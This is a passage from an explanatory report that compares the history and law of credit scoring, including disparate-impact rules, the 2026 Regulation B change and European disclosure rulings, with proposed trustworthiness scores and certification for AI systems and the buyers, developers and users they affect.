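The law firm should choose model A and the shop should choose model B, so any single score would mislead one of them. If the rater published both failure rates, each buyer could weigh them by how much each kind of failure would cost it, although it would still have to check whether the rates were similar in its own product.

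Car insurers kept the credit record but fitted a new score to claims. Even within car insurance, the strength of the link between credit and claims varied by type of cover. Once insurers of AI products have enough claims, they could do the same by finding out which test results predict losses in medical products and which predict losses in customer service. Most buyers have no comparable data, so they are more likely to behave like employers and treat a general score as a sign of good character. AI scores are therefore likely to spread to new uses before anyone has tested them there.

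Lawmakers may find AI scores easier to accept than credit-based insurance scores, because a company can usually choose another model, while a widow can't choose whether her husband's death ruins her credit. A small business would have a stronger objection if it depended on one vendor's software and paid a higher premium because of a fault in a model it didn't select. The insurer would then need to show that the fault mattered for how that business used the model.

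The hiring studies are a reason not to ban AI scores completely. If governments stopped buyers from considering the scores, buyers would probably rely more on a vendor's brand, size and past contracts. A new vendor with an excellent system has none of these, so a good score may be its best evidence. This argument applies only if the score is informative for the buyer's intended use. A narrower rule, like the one most states apply to insurers, would let buyers consider a model's score but forbid them to reject a product for its score alone.

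## Did credit scoring disadvantage some groups, and would AI scores do so?

Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average than white and Asian Americans, so a lender that applies one cutoff to everyone rejects more of them. This gap alone doesn't show that the scores are wrong, since the groups also differ in how often they default. But a score that predicts well overall can still be much less precise for some people. Some laws also bar a lender from using even a precise method if another would serve the lender equally well and exclude fewer people.

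### How a neutral rule can be unlawful

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex, national origin and certain other traits. Under the broader legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this theory for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a diploma or test scores for its better jobs. The Federal Reserve added the theory to Regulation B in 1977 as the "effects test".

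The official commentary on that rule set out the test, as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a legal guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Suppose a lender refuses car loans to anyone whose credit record is less than five years old. The argument then has three steps:

1. **The disparity.** An applicant shows that the rule falls much more heavily on a protected group. For example, 80% of applicants born in the United States meet it, but only 40% of those born in Mexico.
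2. **The business justification.** The lender shows that the rule meets a legitimate business need. In its own data, 8% of borrowers with short records default, compared with 4% of the rest.
3. **The less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant shows that another practice would meet the same need about as well. Suppose the lender could also accept people with short records who had paid their rent on time for two years. Defaults would stay near 4%, and 60% of the applicants born in Mexico would qualify.

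The five-year rule is unlawful if the alternative works; otherwise the rule stands and the gap remains. The test therefore gave lenders a reason to look for methods that predicted equally well and excluded fewer people, but it never required equal approval rates.

### The 2026 rule and what it left in place

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, proposed removing this liability from the regulation. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), adopted the proposal unchanged, appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

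Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. In the example, the applicant would have to show that the lender chose the five-year rule to exclude people born in Mexico.

The CFPB bases its decision mainly on the wording of the Act, which lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. It also worries that lenders who fear lawsuits will take race into account when designing policies, or avoid cheaper methods because they can't foresee the effects on each group. NCLC replies that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended the Act in 1976, and that regulators followed this reading for almost 50 years. A 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices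 as well as its motives. The CFPB answers that such a report can't make up for words missing from the statute. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

Two non-profits and two consultancies sued over the rule on 27 May 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue, among other things, that the CFPB's acting director was not validly appointed. In the complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) and the other plaintiffs say the consultancies have already lost work as lenders respond to the change. If so, some lenders began checking their methods less before the rule took effect. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's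 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Other federal agencies have also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission did so in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

The remaining protections depend on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. Applicants for car loans and credit cards now depend mostly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. Older federal civil rights laws also cover lending but require proof of intentional discrimination.

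States and the industry disagree over how far to go. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, the Mortgage Bankers Association was in court to stop New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which its lawyers called the most aggressive in the country (Lee 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection is strong against a lender that sets a different cutoff for each race, but weaker against one that compares two neutral formulas and applies the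 one with the smaller gap to everybody.

### Did the scores stand in for race?

Few researchers could study credit scores by race, because federal law generally stops lenders from recording an applicant's race except on mortgage applications. For its 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve Board linked its sample of credit records to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. Black and Hispanic people had substantially lower scores on average. The gaps narrowed when the Board accounted for age, location and estimated income, but did not always disappear. The scores still predicted default within every group.

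Like the insurance scores that the FTC studied, credit scores might have got some of their predictive power by acting as a proxy for race. To test this, the Board's staff re-estimated their model using only people of a single race. A variable that only stands in for race should lose its weight in such a sample, because everyone in it is the same race. The scores hardly changed, so the staff concluded that none of the variables was a substantial proxy for race.

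In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012), Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner tested whether credit-scoring variables predict default by standing in for race, sex or age rather than by predicting it within groups. They found no evidence of this for race or sex and limited evidence for age. Their definition of disparate impact is narrower than the legal one, so the result doesn't settle the legal question. A variable that isn't a proxy can still exclude more people from one group, and a lender subject to the effects test would still have to justify it and consider alternatives.

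The problem with age came from the length of a person's credit history, which made older people's scores slightly lower, and younger people's somewhat higher, than they would otherwise have been. Dropping the variable would have made the model much less predictive, so the Board suggested keeping it with the weights from a model estimated without age differences. But those weights also lowered the scores of recent immigrants, who already repaid better than their scores implied. Their short American records looked like those of young people, who tend to repay less well. The Board suggested using new data for immigrants, such as rent payments and credit records from their home countries.

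The Board also compared people who had the same score. Black borrowers repaid less reliably on average than others with the same score, even after the Board adjusted for estimated income and location. The opposite would be expected if the scores understated their ability to repay. Asian borrowers repaid more reliably than their scores predicted. The Board had no data on wealth and too little on employment to explain these differences. Interest rates could be part of the explanation, since Black borrowers paid somewhat higher rates on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores, and higher rates make loans harder to repay.

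### Were scores fairer than loan officers?

Defenders of credit scoring usually argue that it replaced something worse. Credit managers once judged applicants by their dress and manner, and Spiegel's early points system openly counted race and neighbourhood. A modern score applies the same formula to everyone and leaves race out. The Federal Reserve Board thought this consistency might reduce the influence of race on credit decisions.

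The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect well for the whole country. The Board found that credit had become more available to all major racial and ethnic groups over the previous 25 years, but it found no compelling evidence that scoring had helped any group much more than the others. If scoring had removed a lot of racial bias, we might expect Black and Hispanic borrowers to have gained the most. They may have done so in ways the data couldn't show.

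A score also leaves lenders to decide where to advertise, which applicants to help with missing documents and what interest rate to offer. Even an unbiased score can't correct decisions that lenders make without it. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the October lawsuit point out that, as of 2023, mortgage lenders still rejected applicants of colour more often than white applicants with the same credit score, income and loan size, according to Rouzer. Some of that gap may reflect facts the comparison left out, such as savings.

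### Noisier scores for minority borrowers

A score can be free of racial proxies and still be inaccurate for some people. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this using TransUnion records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They inferred each person's race or ethnicity from name and address, and checked how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants.

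Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a gap in the data that Durand also faced in 1941. To work around it, Blattner and Nelson first looked at these applicants' other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card, so the researchers could see whether an applicant fell 90 days behind on one of those in the next two years.

The score's AUC, which measures how often it ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. If a score ranked 85 out of 100 such pairs correctly for other applicants, a 7% lower AUC would mean it ranked about 79 correctly for minority applicants.

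One possible cause is that model builders fit a single formula to everyone, which may suit the majority best. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from 219 credit report variables. They tried training a separate model for each group, and also giving minority applicants more weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning.

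The credit records themselves mattered more. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, past defaults or only one type of loan, which all make future default harder to predict. These differences explained about half of the gap in ranking power. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default. Some of them may have missed payments to lenders that don't report to the bureaus, or had less predictable finances.

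A thin credit file can stay thin because it is thin. A woman who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so her file still has little in it when she next applies. A better scoring formula doesn't help her much, because her file lacks the information it needs.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how much this affects mortgage approvals, using a model of a lender that combines the score with other information. If minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals would go to people who were profitable to lend to all along. The simulation holds the rest of the mortgage market constant, so these figures are less certain than the measured difference in ranking power.

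Noise may also help explain why the Federal Reserve Board found that borrowers with the same score defaulted at different rates depending on their group. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern with scores that contained random error but no bias, as long as the groups' true default rates differed. This happens because an unusually high score is partly due to random error, and error accounts for more of it when most people in the group are riskier.

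### How noise lowers approval rates

A simple example shows how noise can exclude people who are just as good as others. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same true quality, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender sees only a raw score, which equals quality plus random noise. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance of the raw score in group A but only 50% in group B. A careful lender moves each raw score towards the average, and moves it further if the score is noisier:

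estimated quality = share of variance due to quality × raw score

A raw score of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.2 for an applicant in group A but 0.75 for one in group B. If the lender requires an estimate of at least 1, an applicant in group A needs a raw score of 1.25 and one in group B needs 2.

The variance of the estimates equals the share due to quality, so their standard deviation is √0.8 = 0.894 in group A and √0.5 = 0.707 in group B. The proportions who pass are:

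group A: P(Z > 1/0.894) = P(Z > 1.118) = 13.2%

group B: P(Z > 1/0.707) = P(Z > 1.414) = 7.9%

Z is a standard normal variable. With perfect information, 15.9% of each group would pass. The table shows outcomes for 10,000 applicants from each group, rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality above the cutoff | 1,590 | 1,590 |
| Accepted | 1,320 | 790 |
| Accepted, with true quality above the cutoff | 1,020 | 520 |
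| Rejected, despite true quality above the cutoff | 570 | 1,070 |

The lender turns away 36% of the good applicants in group A and 67% of those in group B, although it has no prejudice and makes the best use of what it knows.

Noise has the opposite effect if the lender sets a low cutoff. With a cutoff one standard deviation below the mean, 86.8% of group A and 92.1% of group B would pass, because the lender assumes that people it knows little about are close to average. Noise therefore harms a group most when lenders accept only applicants who are clearly better than average.

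The example also assumes that the lender can tell whose scores are noisy. It isn't allowed to use race to do this, but it can see when a credit file is thin. A lender that ignored the noise and accepted every raw score above 1 would approve 18.6% of group A and 24.0% of group B, then find that its borrowers from group B did worse than expected from their scores.

### Developers with thin files

An AI trustworthiness score could do the same to developers that have little evidence to show. Suppose an insurer covers an AI agent only if tests establish, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Two developers each have an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%. The small developer can afford 300 tests, and its agent must pass all of them to meet the standard, which it has a 22% chance of doing. The large developer can afford 3,000 tests, and its agent can fail up to 20 of them,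 which gives it about a 92% chance of meeting the standard. The large developer is therefore about four times as likely to get cover, even though the agents are equally good and the insurer applies the same rule to both.

Testing costs also fall more heavily on small firms, because they depend on the product rather than on sales. If a product needs 15 rounds of testing a year at $10,000 each, testing costs $150,000 a year. That is 0.15% of revenue for a vendor with $100 million in sales, but 30% for one with $500,000.

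AI certificates are too new for anyone to know how many developers they shut out, and the early evidence is mixed. A small developer can write the documents that federal agencies must request under M-26-04, such as a model card and a user guide. It would have more trouble if an agency also asked for a wide range of benchmark results. ElevenLabs says that companies building on its certified platform need little extra work to get their own certificates. That would help small firms that build products, but it would also give customers a reason to choose a large certified platform over a small firm that develops its own models. More insured products would then depend on the same few systems, which increases the risk of correlated loss.

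Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may never see the logs that would show how their models behave, because users can run them on private servers. Users can also retrain a model or remove its safeguards, and a certificate for the original is weak evidence of how the altered copy behaves. It's possible that nobody has a reason to pay for certification, since the developer might earn nothing from the model. But open weights make testing easier. Any rater can examine the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly change a copy that someone has already downloaded.

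A rater can reduce the harm to new developers by reporting how much evidence a score is based on. A buyer learns more from "no failures in 300 tests" and "15 failures in 3,000" than from a pass and a fail. The buyer could then give the small developer a limited trial, and the logs would add to the developer's record, much as a first credit card adds to a borrower's. Lowering the standard of evidence for everyone would be riskier. The ERC-8004 registry accepted reviews without evidence and soon filled with fake ones.

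### Users hidden by an average

The second harm falls on users, who are neither the rated party nor the relying party. A bank may choose an assistant with an excellent score, and some of its customers may still get much worse service than the score would lead the bank to expect. The clearest case is language, because models learn mainly from text in English and a few other widely written languages and tend to perform worse in languages with less text.

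Suppose 95% of a bank's customers write to it in English and 5% in Somali. The bank compares two assistants:

| | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in English | 98% | 96% |
| Correct answers in Somali | 80% | 96% |
| Average, weighted by customers | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The bank would choose assistant 1 based on the average score. The bank's Somali-speaking customers would then get a wrong answer 20% of the time instead of 4%. The same thing can happen within a language, for example if a voice assistant often mishears people with a certain accent.

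This differs from the noise in credit scores, because the assistant really is worse for these customers and the average hides it. But scores for small groups are also noisy. If a rater draws 1,000 test questions in the same proportions as the bank's customers, only 50 will be in Somali. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 3 points, the rater needs about 680 questions in Somali. Giving the 50 existing questions more weight in the average wouldn't shrink this margin, just as giving minority borrowers more weight did little to make their credit scores more precise.

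Honesty would be even harder to compare across languages, because a test like MASK needs another language model to judge the answers. If the judge is itself weaker in Somali, it could give an honest model a bad score in that language, or give a dishonest model a good one.

More thorough testing would help users but raise costs for small developers. Testing ten languages with 680 questions each would take 6,800 questions, plus a new set whenever the old one leaked. A rater can avoid most of this conflict by certifying each language separately and marking the rest as untested. A start-up that serves only Somali speakers would then pay for one language, and a bank could see whether a well-known model's certificate covers the languages of the customers it wants to serve.

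### Who could sue?

A developer that lost business because of its score could seldom bring a discrimination claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, including business credit, so it might apply if a bank refused a start-up a loan, but it doesn't cover a hospital's choice of software. Being small, new or committed to open weights isn't a protected trait either. A developer with Black owners could sue a buyer that rejected it because of their race, but it would need more evidence than a low test score because, as NCLC notes, the older civil rights laws require proof of intentional discrimination.

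Competitors would have better prospects under business law. If a vendor earned its certificate in English but advertised it as evidence of reliability in 30 languages, a rival that lost customers as a result could sue for false advertising. If several large vendors used their influence over a rater to impose tests that only they could afford, a smaller developer might bring an antitrust claim. The developer would have to show that the tests harmed competition, and the vendors would reply that strict tests protect buyers.

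Users who got worse service could sometimes use disparate-impact law, usually against the company that deployed the system. Suppose a mortgage lender's AI assistant gets 20% of questions wrong in Spanish and 2% in English, and some applicants miss a deadline as a result. Language isn't itself a protected trait, but Spanish speakers could argue that the burden falls on people of particular national origins. The lender might cite the assistant's high average score, but that defence would be weak if another assistant on sale did well in both languages, because the applicants could propose it as the less discriminatory alternative. Separate scores for each language would make that alternative much easier to find.

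The same customers would have a harder case over a car loan. Federal regulators no longer recognise the effects test there, so the customers would have to rely on state law. The 2026 rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" and now covers only its statements. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that serves Spanish speakers badly but never suggests that the lender would treat them worse. The rule kept adverse action notices, so a lender must still explain a refusal, but these notices don't help people who give up before applying.

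## What did disclosure law change, and what would AI scores require?

Before 1970, Americans had no federal right to find out what a credit bureau had written about them. Over the next 40 years, Congress gave them the right to check their record, learn why a lender had refused them, see their score, and receive it automatically with a refusal. European courts and lawmakers have since made the rater, as well as the lender, responsible for explaining a score.

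### Four rights in 40 years

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people learn what was in their file and dispute anything they thought was wrong. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to tell them so and name the bureau. The person can then get a free copy of the report, as the FTC explained to a Senate committee. The law also requires notices from insurers and employers, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a guide in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook.

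The right to dispute a file helps only if the file is wrong. An applicant who is refused because his credit cards are near their limits can read an accurate report and still not know why he was refused. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give applicants a right to the reasons. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, the adverse action notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B doesn't let the lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

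Most borrowers still couldn't see their scores. A 2003 law, the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, gave everyone a free report each year from each national bureau and the right to buy their score. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a lender that uses a score to refuse someone or worsen their terms must include the score in the notice at no charge, with the key factors that lowered it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) describes model notices that lenders can use to combine the two laws' requirements in one letter.

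The factors behind a credit score are not always the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, warns lenders that listing the score factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give the reasons for refusal. Suppose a lender refuses a woman with a score of 780 because her income is too low for the payments. The main factor holding her score down might be a short credit history, but a longer history would not get her this loan.

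### How a lender works out the reasons

A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a lender can find the reasons for a denial by looking at where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. The CFPB accepts either the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff or the average among all applicants.

FICO keeps secret the points each factor earns, but SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, publishes them for its newest score. SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no payment defaults. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA also gives up to 69 points for the age of a person's oldest bank contract and up to 81 for the age of their oldest credit card.

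Suppose an American lender uses only these three criteria and refuses a man who settled an unpaid phone bill 14 months ago and got his first bank account and credit card last month. The averages in the table are invented.

| Criterion | His points | Average, applicants who just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 135 | 250 | 115 | 258 | 123 |
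| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

The phone bill comes first under both methods. The bank contract comes second under one and the credit card under the other, so two lenders using the same scorecard could lawfully give him their reasons in different orders.

The notice can also be brief. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there too long or too briefly. But the lender must name the factors it actually scored, even if their link to repayment isn't obvious.

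An applicant can't learn from lost points what would change the decision. If the man missed the cutoff by 15 points, he only has to wait ten months, because he will gain 17 points two years after he settled his phone bill. He couldn't work this out from the reason "payment defaults".

### When the lender doesn't know

American lenders can tell applicants the key factors behind a score because the bureau supplies those factors along with it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the CJEU, the EU's highest court, concerned a woman in Germany who could get neither the lender nor the bureau to explain her score. The lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

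The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it had calculated the borrower's score but had not made any decision. That argument would have left the borrower with no one to ask for this information, because the lender, which had made the decision, generally didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

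The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. A bureau whose scores lenders rely on this heavily needs a legal basis for its scoring, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

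The second judgment concerned how much a rater must explain. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The rater was the Austrian arm of the company that grew out of Lewis Tappan's agency. It told her that it had given certain data equal weight, and the information it gave her suggested she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

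The CJEU instead required a rater to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is information the man with the phone bill lacked.

A rater that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the rated person may see. A country can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure through a general rule like the one Austria had.

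Germany has since written detailed duties into its own law. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, whoever calculates a score must tell the person on request:

- which of their data and which criteria it used
- how much weight the most influential criteria had
- what the score means
- which scores it produced and who received them

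The person can also contest a decision based on the score and have a human make it. The law bars raters from using certain data, including age, sex, address and payments into and out of a bank account.

### Did disclosure work?

Congress ordered a national study of the accuracy of credit reports. For the main study, published in 2012, the FTC recruited 1,001 people, who checked 2,968 reports with the help of a study associate. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score. After a dispute, the bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people (21%). According to a follow-up FTC report, scores changed for 129 people (13%), and 52 (5%) moved into a different risk tier, which can affect the price of a loan.

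Most errors made little difference to the price of credit, but a few could make a large difference. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. If 200 million people had credit files and errors occurred at the same rate, 10 million people would be in the wrong tier.

The results suggest the right to dispute is useful, since about four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their reports. But they had expert help, and an ordinary borrower may not recognise an error or know how to challenge it. The count also depends on what the bureaus agreed to change. The FTC's follow-up study found that some participants still believed that information they had disputed without success was wrong. More than 40 years after the first disclosure law, the records still contained many errors, and the study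 can't show how many there would have been without the law.

Better evidence exists on the effect of showing people their scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 406,994 customers of the student lender Sallie Mae. All of them could see their FICO score and two reasons for it on the lender's website. The lender also emailed about 90% of them every quarter to say that an updated score was available, and the rest formed the control group.

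In the first year, 32% of the people who got emails looked at their score, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. Email recipients were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a payment at least 30 days late, a 4% relative fall, and their scores rose by an average of 0.7 points. These effects largely lasted for the two years of the study, even among people whose emails stopped after three quarters.

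The averages are small partly because most people never looked. To estimate the effect on those who looked because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues in essence divided the fall in late payments by the rise in viewing:

0.7 / 8 = 0.0875, or about 9 percentage points

By the same method, viewing the page raised a person's score by about 8 points. This estimate assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to look, so it is too high if they also reminded people to pay their bills. In a survey, people who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores but knew no more about how to improve them. Many borrowers therefore seem to have paid on time more often because they learned that their credit was worse than they had thought. The trial tested reminders to existing customers, so a score sent with a refusal might have a different effect.

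SCHUFA's new score is a test of much fuller disclosure. It adds up points for 12 published criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. The bureau launched it on 17 March 2026 and gained more than 900,000 new registered users in about five weeks, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026).

People kept complaining after SCHUFA published the points. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes cases that local advice centres handled between March and May. Some people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had not, and SCHUFA answered their questions with general information. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts scored 695. Others objected that they lost points for moving house or switching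 to a cheaper bank, and some felt pressure to stay with an expensive provider. The advisers chose striking cases, so we can't tell how common these problems are.

These complaints have different remedies. A person who can't work out why their score fell needs a better explanation. The man with €300,000 may understand his score and still object that a measure of creditworthiness should consider savings. More disclosure won't satisfy him, though it lets him object more precisely.

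The published number may also differ from the one a company uses. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, and SCHUFA expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Companies that haven't switched can still refuse a customer because of an older score with different weights, even if the customer has studied all 12 criteria of the new one.

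### Who would hold these rights for an AI score?

A software company could use almost none of these laws against an AI rater. The GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act protect individuals, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover software purchases. New rights would have to come from a new law or a contract, which would also have to specify who receives them.

| Party | What it needs | Who can provide it |
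|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its test results and incident records, with a way to dispute them | Rater |
| Rejected supplier | The main reasons for the rejection | Buyer or insurer, with details from the rater |
| Buyer | The score, the version and settings tested, and the amount of evidence | Rater |
| Person affected | The reasons for the decision about them, and a human review | Organisation that uses the system |

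The right to dispute a record belongs most naturally to the developer. Suppose an incident log lists a $900 refund as an assistant's error because the shop's policy did not allow it. The developer finds that the shop had given the assistant an old policy document with a higher limit. The incident should stay in the product's record, but it shouldn't count against the underlying model. To prove what caused the error, the developer needs to see the conversation and the document, and the shop may have to remove its customer's details first.

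AI vendors often license their models from other companies. If an insurer refuses to cover a vendor because the licensed model scored badly, the vendor can't check the score without access to the developer's record. At a minimum, the vendor needs to know whether the model or its own product caused the refusal, because it could replace the model within weeks.

The gap in the SCHUFA case is likely to reappear with AI scores. A buyer that sees only a grade can't explain why a supplier failed, and the rater can reply that the buyer made the decision. The rater should send the main reasons with the score, as American credit bureaus do. It could identify them with the same lost-points method. Suppose a system fails 12% of tasks with reworded instructions, compared with 5% among systems that barely passed. If it is close to their average on everything else, its failures on reworded instructions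 are the main reason. For a certificate with mandatory controls, the reason is the control that the system failed.

Seeing their scores will probably change large developers' behaviour less than it changed borrowers'. Many of Sallie Mae's customers had overestimated their scores, but a large developer runs many of the same tests before release. A small vendor that builds on someone else's model knows less about that model, so it would learn more from the results.

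The model's score is least useful to the person affected by a decision. Suppose a lender's AI system misreads a woman's payslip and the lender refuses her a loan. She needs to know that the lender recorded her income as $2,400 a month instead of $4,200, and she needs someone with the authority to correct it. Learning that the system reads 99% of payslips correctly would not help her find or fix the error.

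### Reasons that don't reveal the test

Telling a borrower that late payments lowered her score doesn't weaken the score, since the obvious response is to pay on time. But if an AI rater tells a developer exactly which questions its system failed, the developer can train the system on those questions, which could raise its score without making it more trustworthy.

Suppose a rater has 500 secret questions and each system fails 20 of them. If the rater explains every failure, 25 developers could together learn all 500. In practice, different models tend to fail on the same questions, so fewer would leak. But the hard questions, which best distinguish good systems from mediocre ones, would leak first.

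The rater can publish its method without publishing the questions. It can describe each category, give the rules for marking answers, state the number of questions and include a few examples. A developer can use this information to improve its system in general, but it doesn't help a developer that suspects the rater marked a particular answer wrongly. Publishing this much is close to what the CJEU requires of credit raters, which must explain their principles but needn't hand over the algorithm.

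Such errors can be common. If people disagreed with the automated verdicts as often as they did in MASK, they would dispute about 68 of every 500. A rater could show the disputed questions to a neutral reviewer in confidence, just as European raters must show claimed trade secrets to a regulator or court. The reviewer would tell the developer whether the marking was fair without revealing the questions.

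The rater can also publish questions after it stops using them. Outsiders could then find faulty ones, but the explanation would probably come after the developer had replaced the model.

An independent re-test on new questions gives a faster answer, but its value depends on how the rater counts the result. Suppose a system passes if it fails no more than 20 of 500 questions, and that a good system has a true failure rate of 3% and a bad one 5%. The table assumes that appeals follow only a failed first test and use 500 new questions.

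| Appeal rule | Good system rejected | Bad system accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 8% | 18% |
| The second result replaces the first | 0.6% | 33% |
| Both count, with at most 40 failures in 1,000 | 2% | 20% |

Letting the second result replace the first almost eliminates wrongful rejections, but it nearly doubles a bad system's chance of acceptance, because the system can pass by luck on either try. Counting both results together corrects most wrongful rejections and accepts few additional bad systems. An appeal rule should therefore count the first result along with the second, unless the rater made an identifiable mistake.

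### What the new AI laws require

The main AI transparency laws and the document requests in federal memorandum M-26-04 require disclosure about models, but they give a developer few rights against an organisation that scores it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, supported languages, risk assessment results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1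 million per violation.

A buyer could learn from such a report whether a model supports Somali, but not how often its answers in Somali are wrong. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so raters can't use them as a pooled record. They also wouldn't include ordinary failures, such as a wrongly issued refund.

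As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it as of December 2026.

The EU's AI Act does more for buyers and for the people affected. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they suffer significant harm from certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanation would come from the organisation that made the decision, not the developer. The main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the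 European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as credit until as late as December 2027.

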